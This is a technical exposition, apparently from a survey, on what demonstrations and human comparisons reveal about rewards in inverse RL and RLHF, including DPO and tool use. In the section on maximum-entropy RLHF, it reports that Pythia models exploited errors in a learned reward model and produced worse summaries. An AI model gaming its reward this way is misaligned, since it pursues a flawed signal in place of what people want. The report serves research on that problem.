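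The expert may thus prefer an action because it earns more reward immediately or because it leads to a better state, and the learner needs T to tell how much each reason could contribute. Suppose the learner knows that the reward depends only on the current state. Moving then earns no extra immediate reward, so the expert's preference for leaving state 1 must come entirely from future rewards. The observed choices imply that a step in state 2 is worth 1 + 1/(9p) more than a step in state 1, which is 1.11 for p = 1, 1.22 for p = 0.5 and 2.11 for p = 0.1. A learner that doesn't know p can't tell which difference is correct, because the less often moves succeed, the more valuable state 2 must be for the expert to favour moving by the same odds.

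### The log-policy as a reward

A learner can find one reward that fits the demonstrations without knowing anything about the dynamics. If V = 0 in every state, the formula becomes R(s, a) = log π(a | s). This reward produces the right policy because the exponentials of the log-probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so the soft value of every state is log 1 = 0, and its expectation is zero under any T.

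This reward is useful as long as the environment stays the same. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that two policies' returns differ by the same amount under the log-policy as under the true reward if the dynamics and the discount factor don't change. In the example, starting in state 1, the best policy has a return of −3.13 under the log-policy, and a policy that always moves has a return of −7.87. The difference is 4.74, the same as between their true returns of 10 and 5.26.

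The same result lets researchers predict what people would do if an option were removed. Van der Laan and colleagues used a 1987 survey to reconstruct 731 episodes of illness in which employed people decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated that barring visits in the first three days would lower the expected discounted number of visits by about 0.22. The estimated return under the log-policy rose by about 0.4. This return can rise when an option is removed because it leaves out the entropy bonus, which is part of what the model assumes people maximise.

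The log-policy can fail completely when the dynamics change. Suppose the move action now keeps the agent in place and the stay action takes it to the other state. A person who wants to be in state 2 would switch actions. An agent that trains on the old log-policy would still choose the move action in state 1 and the stay action in state 2, because those actions have the higher log-probabilities. It would end up in state 1 and remain there, as if the reward favored state 1.

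### Choosing one reward

To select a single reward from the class compatible with the demonstrations, the learner needs outside information or an assumption. Economists call such an assumption a normalisation. They usually fix the reward of one reference action in every state, often by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Demonstrations from several environments can also narrow the class.

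Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that choices alone do not identify the utilities in dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version of the model. One also has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the private shocks and the utility of a reference alternative. Kang relates this classical result to inverse reinforcement learning, where the same ambiguity appears as potential shaping.

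In the example with p = 1, suppose the learner knows that staying earns 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Putting the stay action into the formula for R gives −1.313 + 0.1V(1) = 0 and −0.313 + 0.1V(2) = 1, so V is 13.13 in both states. The formula then gives 1 for moving out of state 1 and 0 for moving out of state 2, which are the true rewards.

If the learner wrongly assumes that staying earns 0 everywhere, V(2) drops to 3.13, and the formula gives 10 for moving out of state 1 and −10 for moving out of state 2. This reward fits the demonstrations just as well, so more demonstrations would not reveal the mistake. It also ranks all policies correctly as long as the dynamics stay the same. The mistake matters when someone interprets the rewards as the person's actual preferences or uses them under other dynamics.

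### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

An influential earlier method tried to find a reusable reward without a model of the dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine described it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The method trains a policy, which acts in the environment, alongside a classifier called the discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given transition came from the expert rather than from the policy:

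D(s, a, s') = exp(f(s, a, s')) / [exp(f(s, a, s')) + π(a | s)]

Here π is the learner's current policy, and the discriminator learns the function f by fitting D to examples of both kinds. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. In expectation, this is f plus an entropy bonus. The new policy supplies new transitions for the discriminator, and the process repeats.

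Once the policy matches the expert's, the discriminator's best output is always 1/2. This requires exp(f) = π, so f is the logarithm of the expert's policy. The method needs no formula for T because the expert and the learner act in the same environment. A given state and action lead to each next state with the same probability for both, so the transition probabilities cancel when the two are compared. But without further restrictions, the method returns only the log-policy.

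Fu and colleagues therefore also trained a version in which f has the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g is a state-only reward and γh(s') − h(s) is a shaping term. In the example with p = 1, the only solution gives state 2 a reward 1.11 higher than state 1's, which is the state-only answer found above.

With p = 0.5 there is no exact solution. A move from state 1 sometimes ends in state 1 and sometimes in state 2. If h differs between the two states, f takes two values for the same state and action, but the expert's log-probability for that action has only one. If h is the same in both states, f has the same value for the better action and the worse one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) lists state-only rewards and deterministic transitions among the conditions under which the adversarial method recovers the reward. Its own procedure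 can use the adversarial method, but only to estimate the expert's policy.

### Estimating a reward from sampled transitions

That procedure, GenPQR, starts from recorded transitions (s, a, s') and allows the reward to depend on the action. It assumes an entropy-regularised expert with β = 1 and a known discount factor. The user also supplies a normalisation, consisting of a reference distribution μ(a | s) over actions and the average reward g(s) that these actions earn in each state. A single reference action is a special case. The computation has three steps:

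1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and let u(s, a) be the logarithm of the predicted probability.
2. Set Q to zero. Then repeatedly compute u(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(b | s')Q(s', b) for each recorded transition, summing over actions b, and fit a new Q to these targets by regression on s and a.
3. Return the reward Q(s, a) − Σ μ(b | s)Q(s, b) + g(s).

The learner uses the recorded next states in place of the transition probabilities T, so it never has to estimate T. When the same state and action lead to different next states, the regression averages over them, which approximates the expectation in the formula for R.

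With n transitions and function classes of limited complexity, the root-mean-square error over the expert's states and actions shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Another term, for how poorly the regression can represent Q, doesn't shrink with n. The bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example, and a factor that grows when the data rarely cover the reference actions or the states they lead to.

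The part of the error that comes from the classifier grows by a further factor of one over the square root of the smallest action probability. In the example, this factor is 1.9 at β = 1 but 12 at β = 5, when the expert makes the wrong choice only 0.7 per cent of the time. More competent experts are harder to learn from in this respect, because the size of a preference can be inferred only from how often the expert acts against it.

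In simulations, GenPQR did better than DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Geng and colleagues that requires a fixed reference action. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common reference action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. The test environment had deterministic transitions, so these results don't show how well the regressions work when transitions are random.

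### Intervals, least squares and fast rates

Often one needs only a single number that depends on the reward, such as how much better a new policy would do, and a confidence interval for it. Van der Laan and colleagues first estimate the number from the log-policy, then add a correction for the bias that flexible machine-learning methods introduce. The correction averages prediction errors over the recorded transitions, giving more weight to those the new policy would visit often.

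The error shrinks as 1/√n in the number of trajectories, and no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. This requires every action to have a probability well above zero and the log-policy estimate to converge faster than n^(−1/4). Some of the other estimates may converge slowly if the ones they multiply converge quickly. In a simulation with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014, and the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 97 per cent of runs. The guarantee applies to such summary numbers, not to the whole reward function.

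Belomestny and colleagues pick the compatible reward with the smallest mean square over the states and actions that the expert visits, which avoids choosing a reference action. For the expert in the two-state example, this reward is −0.77 for staying in state 1, −0.21 for moving out of it, 0.28 for staying in state 2 and −0.27 for moving out. It produces the same noisy expert as the original reward, but they choose it for mathematical convenience and don't claim that it is what the person values.

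Their estimate improves more slowly when there are more state variables, d, and faster when the soft Q-function is smoother, as measured by k, roughly the number of derivatives it has. If the learner could compute the least-squares step exactly, the squared error after N recorded steps would shrink as N^(−2k/(2k + d)), up to logarithmic factors. With k = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data for two state variables and 11 times as much for ten. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a version of the problem in which the shaping function is fixed.

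However, the exact step requires T. When T is unknown, they approximate it with a limited set of basis functions and solve the resulting equations step by step along a second, independent record of the expert. The approximation adds errors, and the bound on one of them includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴. At γ = 0.9 that factor is 10,000, so the guarantee is weak for data sets of ordinary size.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study episodes of fixed length and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For each candidate reward, their method computes the highest entropy-regularised return that any policy could achieve and subtracts the return of the expert's recorded trajectories. It then selects the reward with the smallest gap. They prove that with n expert trajectories, the squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/n, with errors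 weighted by how much they affect behaviour. They also prove that the mismatch between the expert's trajectory distribution and the learned policy's shrinks at the same rate, apart from any mismatch that the features make unavoidable. Earlier guarantees for the corresponding loss gave only a 1/√n rate.

The word "fast" refers to squared quantities. A squared error of order 1/n means an error of order 1/√n, the same as for GenPQR. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result has the advantage that it doesn't need the data to cover every state, and it still holds, relative to the best available reward, when no weighted sum of the features explains the expert exactly. But the method assumes access to the decision process, since it has to find the best policy for each candidate reward. A learner with unknown dynamics would first have to explore, and the 1/n rate doesn't account for that exploration.

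## What do comparisons between behaviours reveal about the reward?

A demonstration shows what a person chose before they knew how the choice would turn out, so the learner needs the dynamics T to interpret it. Someone who compares two clips has already seen what happened. The probability of the collected data is then the probability that these clips came up, which depends on T, multiplied by the probability of the answers given the clips, which depends on the reward. The first factor is the same for every candidate reward, so the learner can ignore it when searching for the reward that makes the data most probable.

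The learner can therefore fit a reward before it knows T, provided people judge a clip by its summed reward, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. T still affects which transitions appear in the clips.

### Fragments and whole trajectories

Suppose a person compares every possible pair of trajectory fragments so often that the learner knows each preference probability exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine the reward of every possible transition (Theorem 3.8). Their proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, which consists of one state and has a return of zero. The person prefers the transition with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−βR(s, a, s'))), so

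R(s, a, s') = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P))

At β = 1, a preference of 73 per cent corresponds to a reward of 1. The comparisons leave only the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined. If the learner doesn't know β, it recovers βR, which is the reward up to scale.

In the two-state example, consider the one-step fragments 1 → 2 and 2 → 2, with β = 1. Under the original reward both earn 1, so a person chooses each half the time. Under the shaped reward, with Φ(2) = 5, they earn 5.5 and 0.5. The difference is 5, so the person chooses 1 → 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5)) = 0.993. A few answers would be enough to tell these rewards apart, although they have the same optimal policies under all dynamics and even a noisy expert would behave the same under both. The comparisons therefore reveal more than the learner needs to find a good policy.

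Comparisons also detect S'-redistribution. In the earlier example with p = 0.8, the reward for a successful move changed from 1 to −11, and the reward for a failed move changed from 0 to 48. This change doesn't affect any expert's behaviour, but a person comparing a successful move with a failed one prefers the success 73 per cent of the time under the original reward and practically never under the new one.

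Studies don't use empty clips, and most compare clips of equal length. Adding a constant to every reward then changes both returns by the same amount, so researchers can't infer the constant from people's answers. This is harmless in the two-state example, but not when episodes can end at different times. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be one reason researchers often force every episode to have the same length.

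Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less than comparisons of fragments. Shaping lowers the return of a whole trajectory by Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. If every episode begins in state 1, where Φ is 0, the shaped reward in the example predicts the same answers as the original. If some episodes begin in state 2, the person can compare the best trajectories from the two states. Both have return 10 under the original reward, but the shaped returns are 10 and 5, so the predicted probability of preferring the trajectory from state 1 again changes from 0.5 to 0.993. In general, by Theorem 3.9, such comparisons determine the reward up to shaping with the same potential in every starting state and the rewards of unreachable transitions.

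Comparisons of whole trajectories are more useful than a noisy expert's demonstrations to a learner that doesn't know the dynamics, because they rule out S'-redistribution among the reachable transitions. The only ambiguity left among those transitions is potential shaping, which is harmless under any dynamics. Unreachable transitions can still cause problems if they become reachable later.

### What people's mistakes reveal

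A person who sometimes gives the wrong answer can reveal more about the reward than one who never does. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action that earns 0, or a risky one that earns r or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if r is above 10. But a person who never errs, and who judges each outcome by its reward, always ranks earning r above earning 0, and earning 0 above earning −10. This ranking is the same for r = 11 as for r = 9, so no number of answers from this person can show which action is better.

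A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model makes more mistakes when the returns are close. At β = 0.1, this person prefers safety to losing 73 per cent of the time, and prefers winning to safety 75 per cent of the time if r = 11 and 71 per cent if r = 9. The learner can therefore infer from these rates whether the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. At β = 1, the person would choose safety over winning only about once in 60,000 comparisons if r = 11 and once in 8,000 if r = 9. The learner could still distinguish the two cases in principle, but it would need a great many comparisons.

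By Theorem 3.10, noiseless comparisons of fragments never determine the scale of the reward or the rewards of impossible transitions. At worst, they also leave open every change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero. The environment determines where a problem falls between these limits. For example, if one action earns 1, another earns 1.9, and γ is 0.9, then taking the first action twice ties with taking the second once, which fixes the ratio between their rewards. In the two-state example, the reward takes only the values 0 and 1, so any change that preserves the order and keeps zero at zero only changes the scale, and noiseless comparisons are enough.

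Another way to learn the size of rewards is to ask about lotteries. In the safe-or-risky example, one could ask whether the person prefers the safe outcome to an even chance of winning or losing. A person who maximises expected return takes the gamble exactly when r is above 10, so a single error-free answer shows whether r is above 10.

| What the person compares | Answers | What remains undetermined |
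|---|---|---|
| Fragments (Theorem 3.8) | Bradley–Terry, known β | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Whole trajectories (3.9) | Bradley–Terry, known β | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Fragments (3.10) | No errors | Scale and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves order and zero |
| Whole trajectories (3.11) | No errors | At least the shaping and unreachable rewards above, and scale |
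| Lotteries over whole trajectories (3.12) | No errors | Exactly the shaping and unreachable rewards above, and scale |

Skalse and colleagues stress that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose a person picks the worse outcome 10 per cent of the time, however large the difference is. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and sees each pair of outcomes equally often, will place safety halfway between winning and losing, and so rate the two actions as equally good whatever r is. More answers would only make it more certain of that rating.

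The learner doesn't always need the exact Bradley–Terry formula. If mistakes become rarer as the difference in return grows, and this relationship is the same for every pair, the learner can still tell which of two differences is larger, which is enough to choose between the safe and the risky action. This fails if people judge some kinds of clips more carefully than others, or see only part of what happened.

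### When people decline to choose

Sometimes a person can't say which of two behaviours is better, for instance because one route is faster and the other safer. Researchers often discard such answers, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) use them as data in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. A person may prefer either trajectory, call the two equal, or call them incomparable. The model assumes each trajectory has a separate return for each objective. The sum of the differences in these returns determines how strongly the person leans toward one trajectory, and a wider spread among the differences makes the answer "incomparable" more likely.

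The learner can always recover the sum from enough varied comparisons. If there is only one objective, this determines the reward up to a constant, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If there are two, the sum and the spread determine both differences, but not which difference belongs to which objective. The learner can recover the spread only relative to how readily the person calls trajectories incomparable.

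With three or more objectives, infinitely many rewards fit the answers. For example, the differences (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and the same spread, so the model predicts the same answers for both. But the first trajectory is at least as good as the second on every objective when the differences are (3, 0, 0), and worse on one objective when they are (2, 2, −1). These are mathematical results about an idealised person, and Drago and colleagues illustrate them only in a small grid world.

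### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Knox and colleagues illustrate their objection to summed reward with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip therefore has the higher summed reward, even though its car is about to crash.

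They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much expected return its decisions gave up compared with optimal ones:

regret = Σ [V⋆(sₜ) − Q⋆(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A⋆(sₜ, aₜ), summing over the steps of the clip

The probability of preferring clip 1 is then 1/(1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)). If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, a clip's regret simplifies to V⋆(start) − (summed reward + V⋆(end)). The model therefore accounts for both the reward earned during the clip and the state in which the clip ends.

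In the two-state example with p = 1, the transitions 1 → 2 and 2 → 2 both result from optimal actions. Both have zero regret under the original reward and the shaped reward, so the predicted preference between them is 0.5 in either case. With p = 0.8, a successful and a failed move from state 1 also have the same regret, because the decision was the same. If preferences depended on summed reward instead, the person would prefer the successful move.

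Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons always identify the set of optimal policies in the environment. Optimal clips have a regret of zero and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal. This holds whether or not the person makes errors, and any errors need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In the safe-or-risky example, a person who never errs now prefers the risky action when r = 11 and the safe one when r = 9, whatever the outcome in the clip.

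Regret is harder to use when the dynamics are unknown, because V⋆ and Q⋆ depend on T. To calculate how likely an answer is under a candidate reward, the learner has to know which actions would be optimal. Regret also depends on the reward only through A⋆, and Skalse and colleagues show that A⋆ determines the reward only up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Regret-based comparisons therefore reveal no more about the reward than a noisy expert's demonstrations do. They also require the person to know what good behaviour looks like in that environment.

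To test the model, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After excluding people who seemed to misunderstand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answers people actually gave. Even with the difference in summed reward held fixed, people tended to prefer the clip that left the vehicle in a better position.

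Both models led to near-optimal policies when trained on about 180 answers or more, but the regret model did so more often with fewer answers. These results support including the start and end of a clip in the model, but the game was deterministic, so they don't show how people judge good and bad luck. The participants had also learned the rewards and the rules beforehand.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge behaviours by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The reward it fits is then an estimate of the optimal advantage A⋆. If the estimate were exact, using it as the reward would leave the optimal policies unchanged. In the two-state example, the learned reward would be 0 for each best action and −1 for each mistake, which is the noisy expert's log-policy plus a constant. Like the log-policy,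 this reward can fail when the dynamics change.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) follows up on this idea by trying to bring people's answers closer to a chosen preference model. The summed-reward and regret models predict the same preferences if two clips have deterministic transitions, begin in the same state and run to the end of the episode. This is because the value of the starting state cancels and no reward remains to be earned. Comparisons of complete answers from a language model meet these conditions.

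### Language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In this decision process, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. During training, the initial state is a prompt from a stored collection. Many papers simplify this by treating the whole response y to a prompt x as a single action with reward r(x, y).

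People usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer y₁ to y₂ depends only on r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) therefore calls r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) equivalent. This ambiguity is also a case of potential shaping, with f(x) = −Φ(x). Theorem 3.9 required the potential to have the same value at every starting state because it assumed that people also compare trajectories from different starting states. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, the reward has a separate unknown constant for each prompt.

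### One reward per class

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. It starts from an objective with two parts. The model should earn a high reward, but it pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. (Papers on DPO usually write β for this weight.) The derivation has four steps:

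1. For any reward r, the best policy is π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = α log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + α log Z(x).
3. The term α log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses. This is convenient, because nobody could add up the terms for every possible response.
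4. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−(h₁ − h₂))), where h = α log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] for each response. DPO adjusts π to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

The quantity h is itself a reward, and it is the only one of this form in its class. The average of exp(h/α) over responses from π_ref must be 1, because the probabilities under π add up to 1. Adding f(x) to h would multiply that average by exp(f(x)/α), so the sum has the same form only if f(x) is zero. DPO thus picks one reward per class by fixing this average at 1 for every prompt. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates the result and notes that the equivalence also holds for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two responses. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the derivation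 assumes that π can represent any policy and that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Scores from different prompts are not comparable. Suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, which the reference model chooses equally often, and α is 1. The true rewards are 10 and 9 for the first prompt and 1 and 0 for the second. Subtracting log Z(x) turns both pairs into 0.38 and −0.62, so the response worth 9 scores lower than the response worth 1. This doesn't matter for choosing between responses to one prompt, but it would mislead someone who used the scores to find prompts that the model handles badly. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, since each involves only one prompt.

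*From r to Q\** (2024) derives the same method token by token. For each token, α log(π/π_ref) is the soft advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), with the KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus. Because appending a token has only one possible result, Q(s, a) is the token's reward plus the value of the next state. Summing the advantages over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus V(x), the value of the prompt. V(x) equals α log Z(x), so the two derivations agree. The cancellation requires both responses to start from the same prompt and run to the end.

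### Leaving out the reference model

Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus removes the need for a reference model. The reward then becomes α log π(y | x) plus a function of the prompt, which cancels as before. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that this form can also represent every class of equivalent rewards. The comparisons therefore determine as much about the reward without a reference model as with one.

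The two versions can still behave very differently in training. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show that the entropy version leads to SimPO when combined with a correction for length and a fixed margin between the better and the worse response. SimPO is a popular method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and it works well on such data. They then tested the entropy bonus online, where the model keeps writing new responses and a learned reward model scores them. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts.

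At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, all three models overoptimised. They exploited errors in the learned reward, and their summaries got worse. Lower learning rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimised at every setting of the bonus and did no better than before training.

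Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to the KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from the reference and so pulls it back. The entropy bonus has no such effect, because it rewards the model for making its own responses less probable. This explanation is plausible, but they ran each configuration only once, on one task with fairly small models, and another language model judged the summaries. Still, the experiment illustrates a limit of the identifiability results, which assume that people have compared every possible response. With finite data, the learned reward can be wrong about responses unlike those people compared.

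### When the model uses tools

When a language model can search the web or run code, its environment's dynamics are no longer fully known, because the results depend on the tools. The transcripts include these results, so people can compare finished transcripts, and a learner can fit a reward to their comparisons without knowing how the tools behave.

The comparisons need to cover whole transcripts. If people only compare answers written after the same search result, the learner can infer the reward only up to a separate unknown constant for each result. It can then choose the best answer to a given result, but it can't compare the value of different results, so it can't work out which query to send.

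DPO also has a problem when the model uses a tool, because its derivation assumes that the action determines the next state. A tool can return different results for the same call, so Q(s, a) is an average over those results. The advantages then sum to the total reward minus V(x) minus a luck term, which measures how much better the results were than expected. Two transcripts for the same prompt usually differ in luck, so this term doesn't cancel when DPO compares them.

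For example, suppose a model can either answer from memory, for a reward of 0, or search. Searching has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a good answer worth 5 and otherwise leads to a harmful one worth −10, so its average reward is −1. Let α be 1, and let the reference model search half the time. The best policy under the KL penalty then searches 27 per cent of the time.

Now people with β = 1 compare searches with answers from memory. They almost always prefer a successful search and almost never a failed one, so searching wins about 60 per cent of the comparisons. If DPO trains only on the tokens the model wrote, it can't distinguish a successful search from a failed one, and it learns to search 60 per cent of the time. A learner that first fits a reward to the transcripts can recover the rewards of 5 and −10. After using the tool often enough to estimate its success rate, it can find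 the correct policy.

DPO would also find the correct policy if people judged the decision to search instead of its result. They would then prefer searching in 27 per cent of comparisons, whether or not the search they saw succeeded. To judge that way, they would have to know how often searches succeed.

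## How much exploration and feedback does it take when the dynamics are unknown?

A real learner takes a limited number of steps in its environment and gets a limited amount of human data, so its estimates of the dynamics and the reward are both somewhat wrong. More steps improve its estimate of the dynamics, and more human answers or demonstrations improve its estimate of the reward. How much of each it needs depends on how strongly each error affects its policy.

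### How the two errors add up

A standard result called the simulation lemma gives a limit. Let r(s, a) be the average reward for taking action a in state s, between 0 and R_max. Suppose the learner's estimate of r is off by at most ε_R for every state and action. Suppose also that its next-state probabilities are off by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Then the value it computes for any policy is off by at most

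ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T R_max/(2(1 − γ)²)

To derive this, let D be the largest gap between the computed and the true value of any state. By the Bellman equations, the gap in one state has three parts:

- The reward error adds at most ε_R.
- The values of the next states may be wrong, which adds at most γD.
- The learner weights the next states by the wrong probabilities. Their true values lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ). Subtracting the midpoint of this range from every value changes nothing, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and then no value is larger than R_max/(2(1 − γ)) in size. This part is therefore at most γε_T R_max/(2(1 − γ)).

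So D is at most ε_R + γε_T R_max/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the bound.

With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the reward term is 0.1 and the dynamics term is 0.45, compared with a highest possible return of 10. The dynamics error matters more here because an agent that ends up in the wrong state can lose all its later rewards. Estimation errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing the dynamics term to 0.1 would take about 20 times as many samples.

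If the learner estimates R(s, a, s') instead, its average rewards also depend on its estimated dynamics. The factor γ then drops out of the second term, which rises to 0.5. The two-state example can come close to this limit. Suppose staying in state 2 fails with probability 0.005 and leaves the agent in state 1, where the move action never works. State 2 is then worth 9.52, but a learner that overlooked these failures would compute 10. The same 0.005 error in a transition probability hardly matters in the original example, where the value of state 1 falls by only 0.005 if p is 0.995 instead of 1.

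An agent that picks the policy it estimates to be best can lose up to twice the error bound, because it may overrate that policy and underrate the truly best one. With the errors above, its regret is at most 1.1 for average rewards.

Potential shaping doesn't affect the agent's choice, so for a reward of the form R(s, a, s') one can measure ε_R from the nearest shaped version of the true reward. There is no similar adjustment for the dynamics term.

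### Acting, asking and refitting

The usual way to reduce both errors is to repeat a cycle in which the agent acts, people compare clips of its behavior, the reward model is refit to their comparisons, and the agent trains on the new reward. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time. They trained several copies of the reward model and showed people the pairs of clips on which the copies disagreed most, although in some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

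People took three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison query. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. Atari games took 5,500 answers, with more mixed results. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to collect. The experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The agents needed far more interaction with the environment than human feedback. One that learned to drive alongside other cars used about 1,300 answers and 4 million frames of play.

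The timing of the questions also mattered. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long volleys. The early clips came from an agent that played badly, so the learner had no comparisons of the situations a better agent reaches.

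A more recent version of the loop, by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, also keeps an explicit estimate of the dynamics. The learner starts with a stored set of comparisons and a probability distribution over possible rewards and dynamics. Each episode then has four steps:

1. Draw two guesses from the distribution, each consisting of a reward and a set of dynamics.
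2. Compute the best policy for each guess.
3. Run both policies once and ask a person, the rater, which trajectory is better.
4. Update the distribution.

When the evidence is strong, the two guesses agree and lead to similar behaviour. The comparisons therefore tend to concern whatever is still uncertain.

The rater may judge by their own noisy version of the true reward, whose accuracy depends on a parameter λ, and may answer inconsistently, following the Bradley–Terry model with consistency β. The analysis assumes finitely many states, all of them reachable, and returns that are weighted sums of known features. After K episodes of H steps, the final policy's regret is at most of order √(S²AH³/K), where S and A are now the numbers of states and actions. (This and the bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors.) Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes.

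Agnihotri and colleagues also prove that, if the rater is competent, the bound falls exponentially as the number of stored comparisons grows. This result calls for caution because their formula ignores which states the comparisons cover, and no number of comparisons can show what to do in a state that never appears in them.

The exact method is too slow for large problems, so Agnihotri and colleagues also give a practical version, which fits the reward and dynamics to randomly reweighted data and treats each fit as a draw from the distribution. In two small simulated environments, RiverSwim and MountainCar, this version had lower regret than two earlier methods, although one of those received none of the stored comparisons. With a text-to-image model, it also produced higher-scoring images than one of the two. These are research benchmarks, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that developers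 of large models usually collect preferences in fixed batches because asking people during training is impractical.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms expect a numerical reward. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, place an interface between such an algorithm and the person. The interface keeps a list of all candidate rewards that fit the answers so far. Each time the algorithm needs a reward for some behaviour, there are two cases:

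- If the remaining candidates nearly agree on how much better or worse it is than a fixed reference, the interface returns that number without asking anyone.
- Otherwise, the person compares the behaviour with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and removes the candidates that no longer fit.

The returned rewards are slightly wrong, but errors of ε/H per step add up to at most ε over an episode, as in the reward term of the simulation lemma. Wang and colleagues show that algorithms for small, finite environments tolerate errors of this size without needing more episodes.

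If people compare single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the learner can come within ε of the best return after about H³SA/ε² episodes, the same number as with a numerical reward. It also needs about H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons, where α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. The number of comparisons can easily exceed the number of episodes. With S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and episodes of H = 10 steps, it is 40/α² times as large, ignoring constant factors.

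The slope α matters because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the difference grows. At β = 1, a difference of 1 gives a slope of 0.197, so 1/α² is about 26. Two 10-step trajectories can differ by 10, which gives a slope of about 0.000045 and makes 1/α² almost 500 million. This is the worst case, and a reference of middling quality reduces the largest difference.

Shorter clips aren't always better, though. In robotics tests with simulated answers, Christiano and colleagues found that the learner learned much less from each comparison of single frames than from each comparison of clips lasting one or two seconds.

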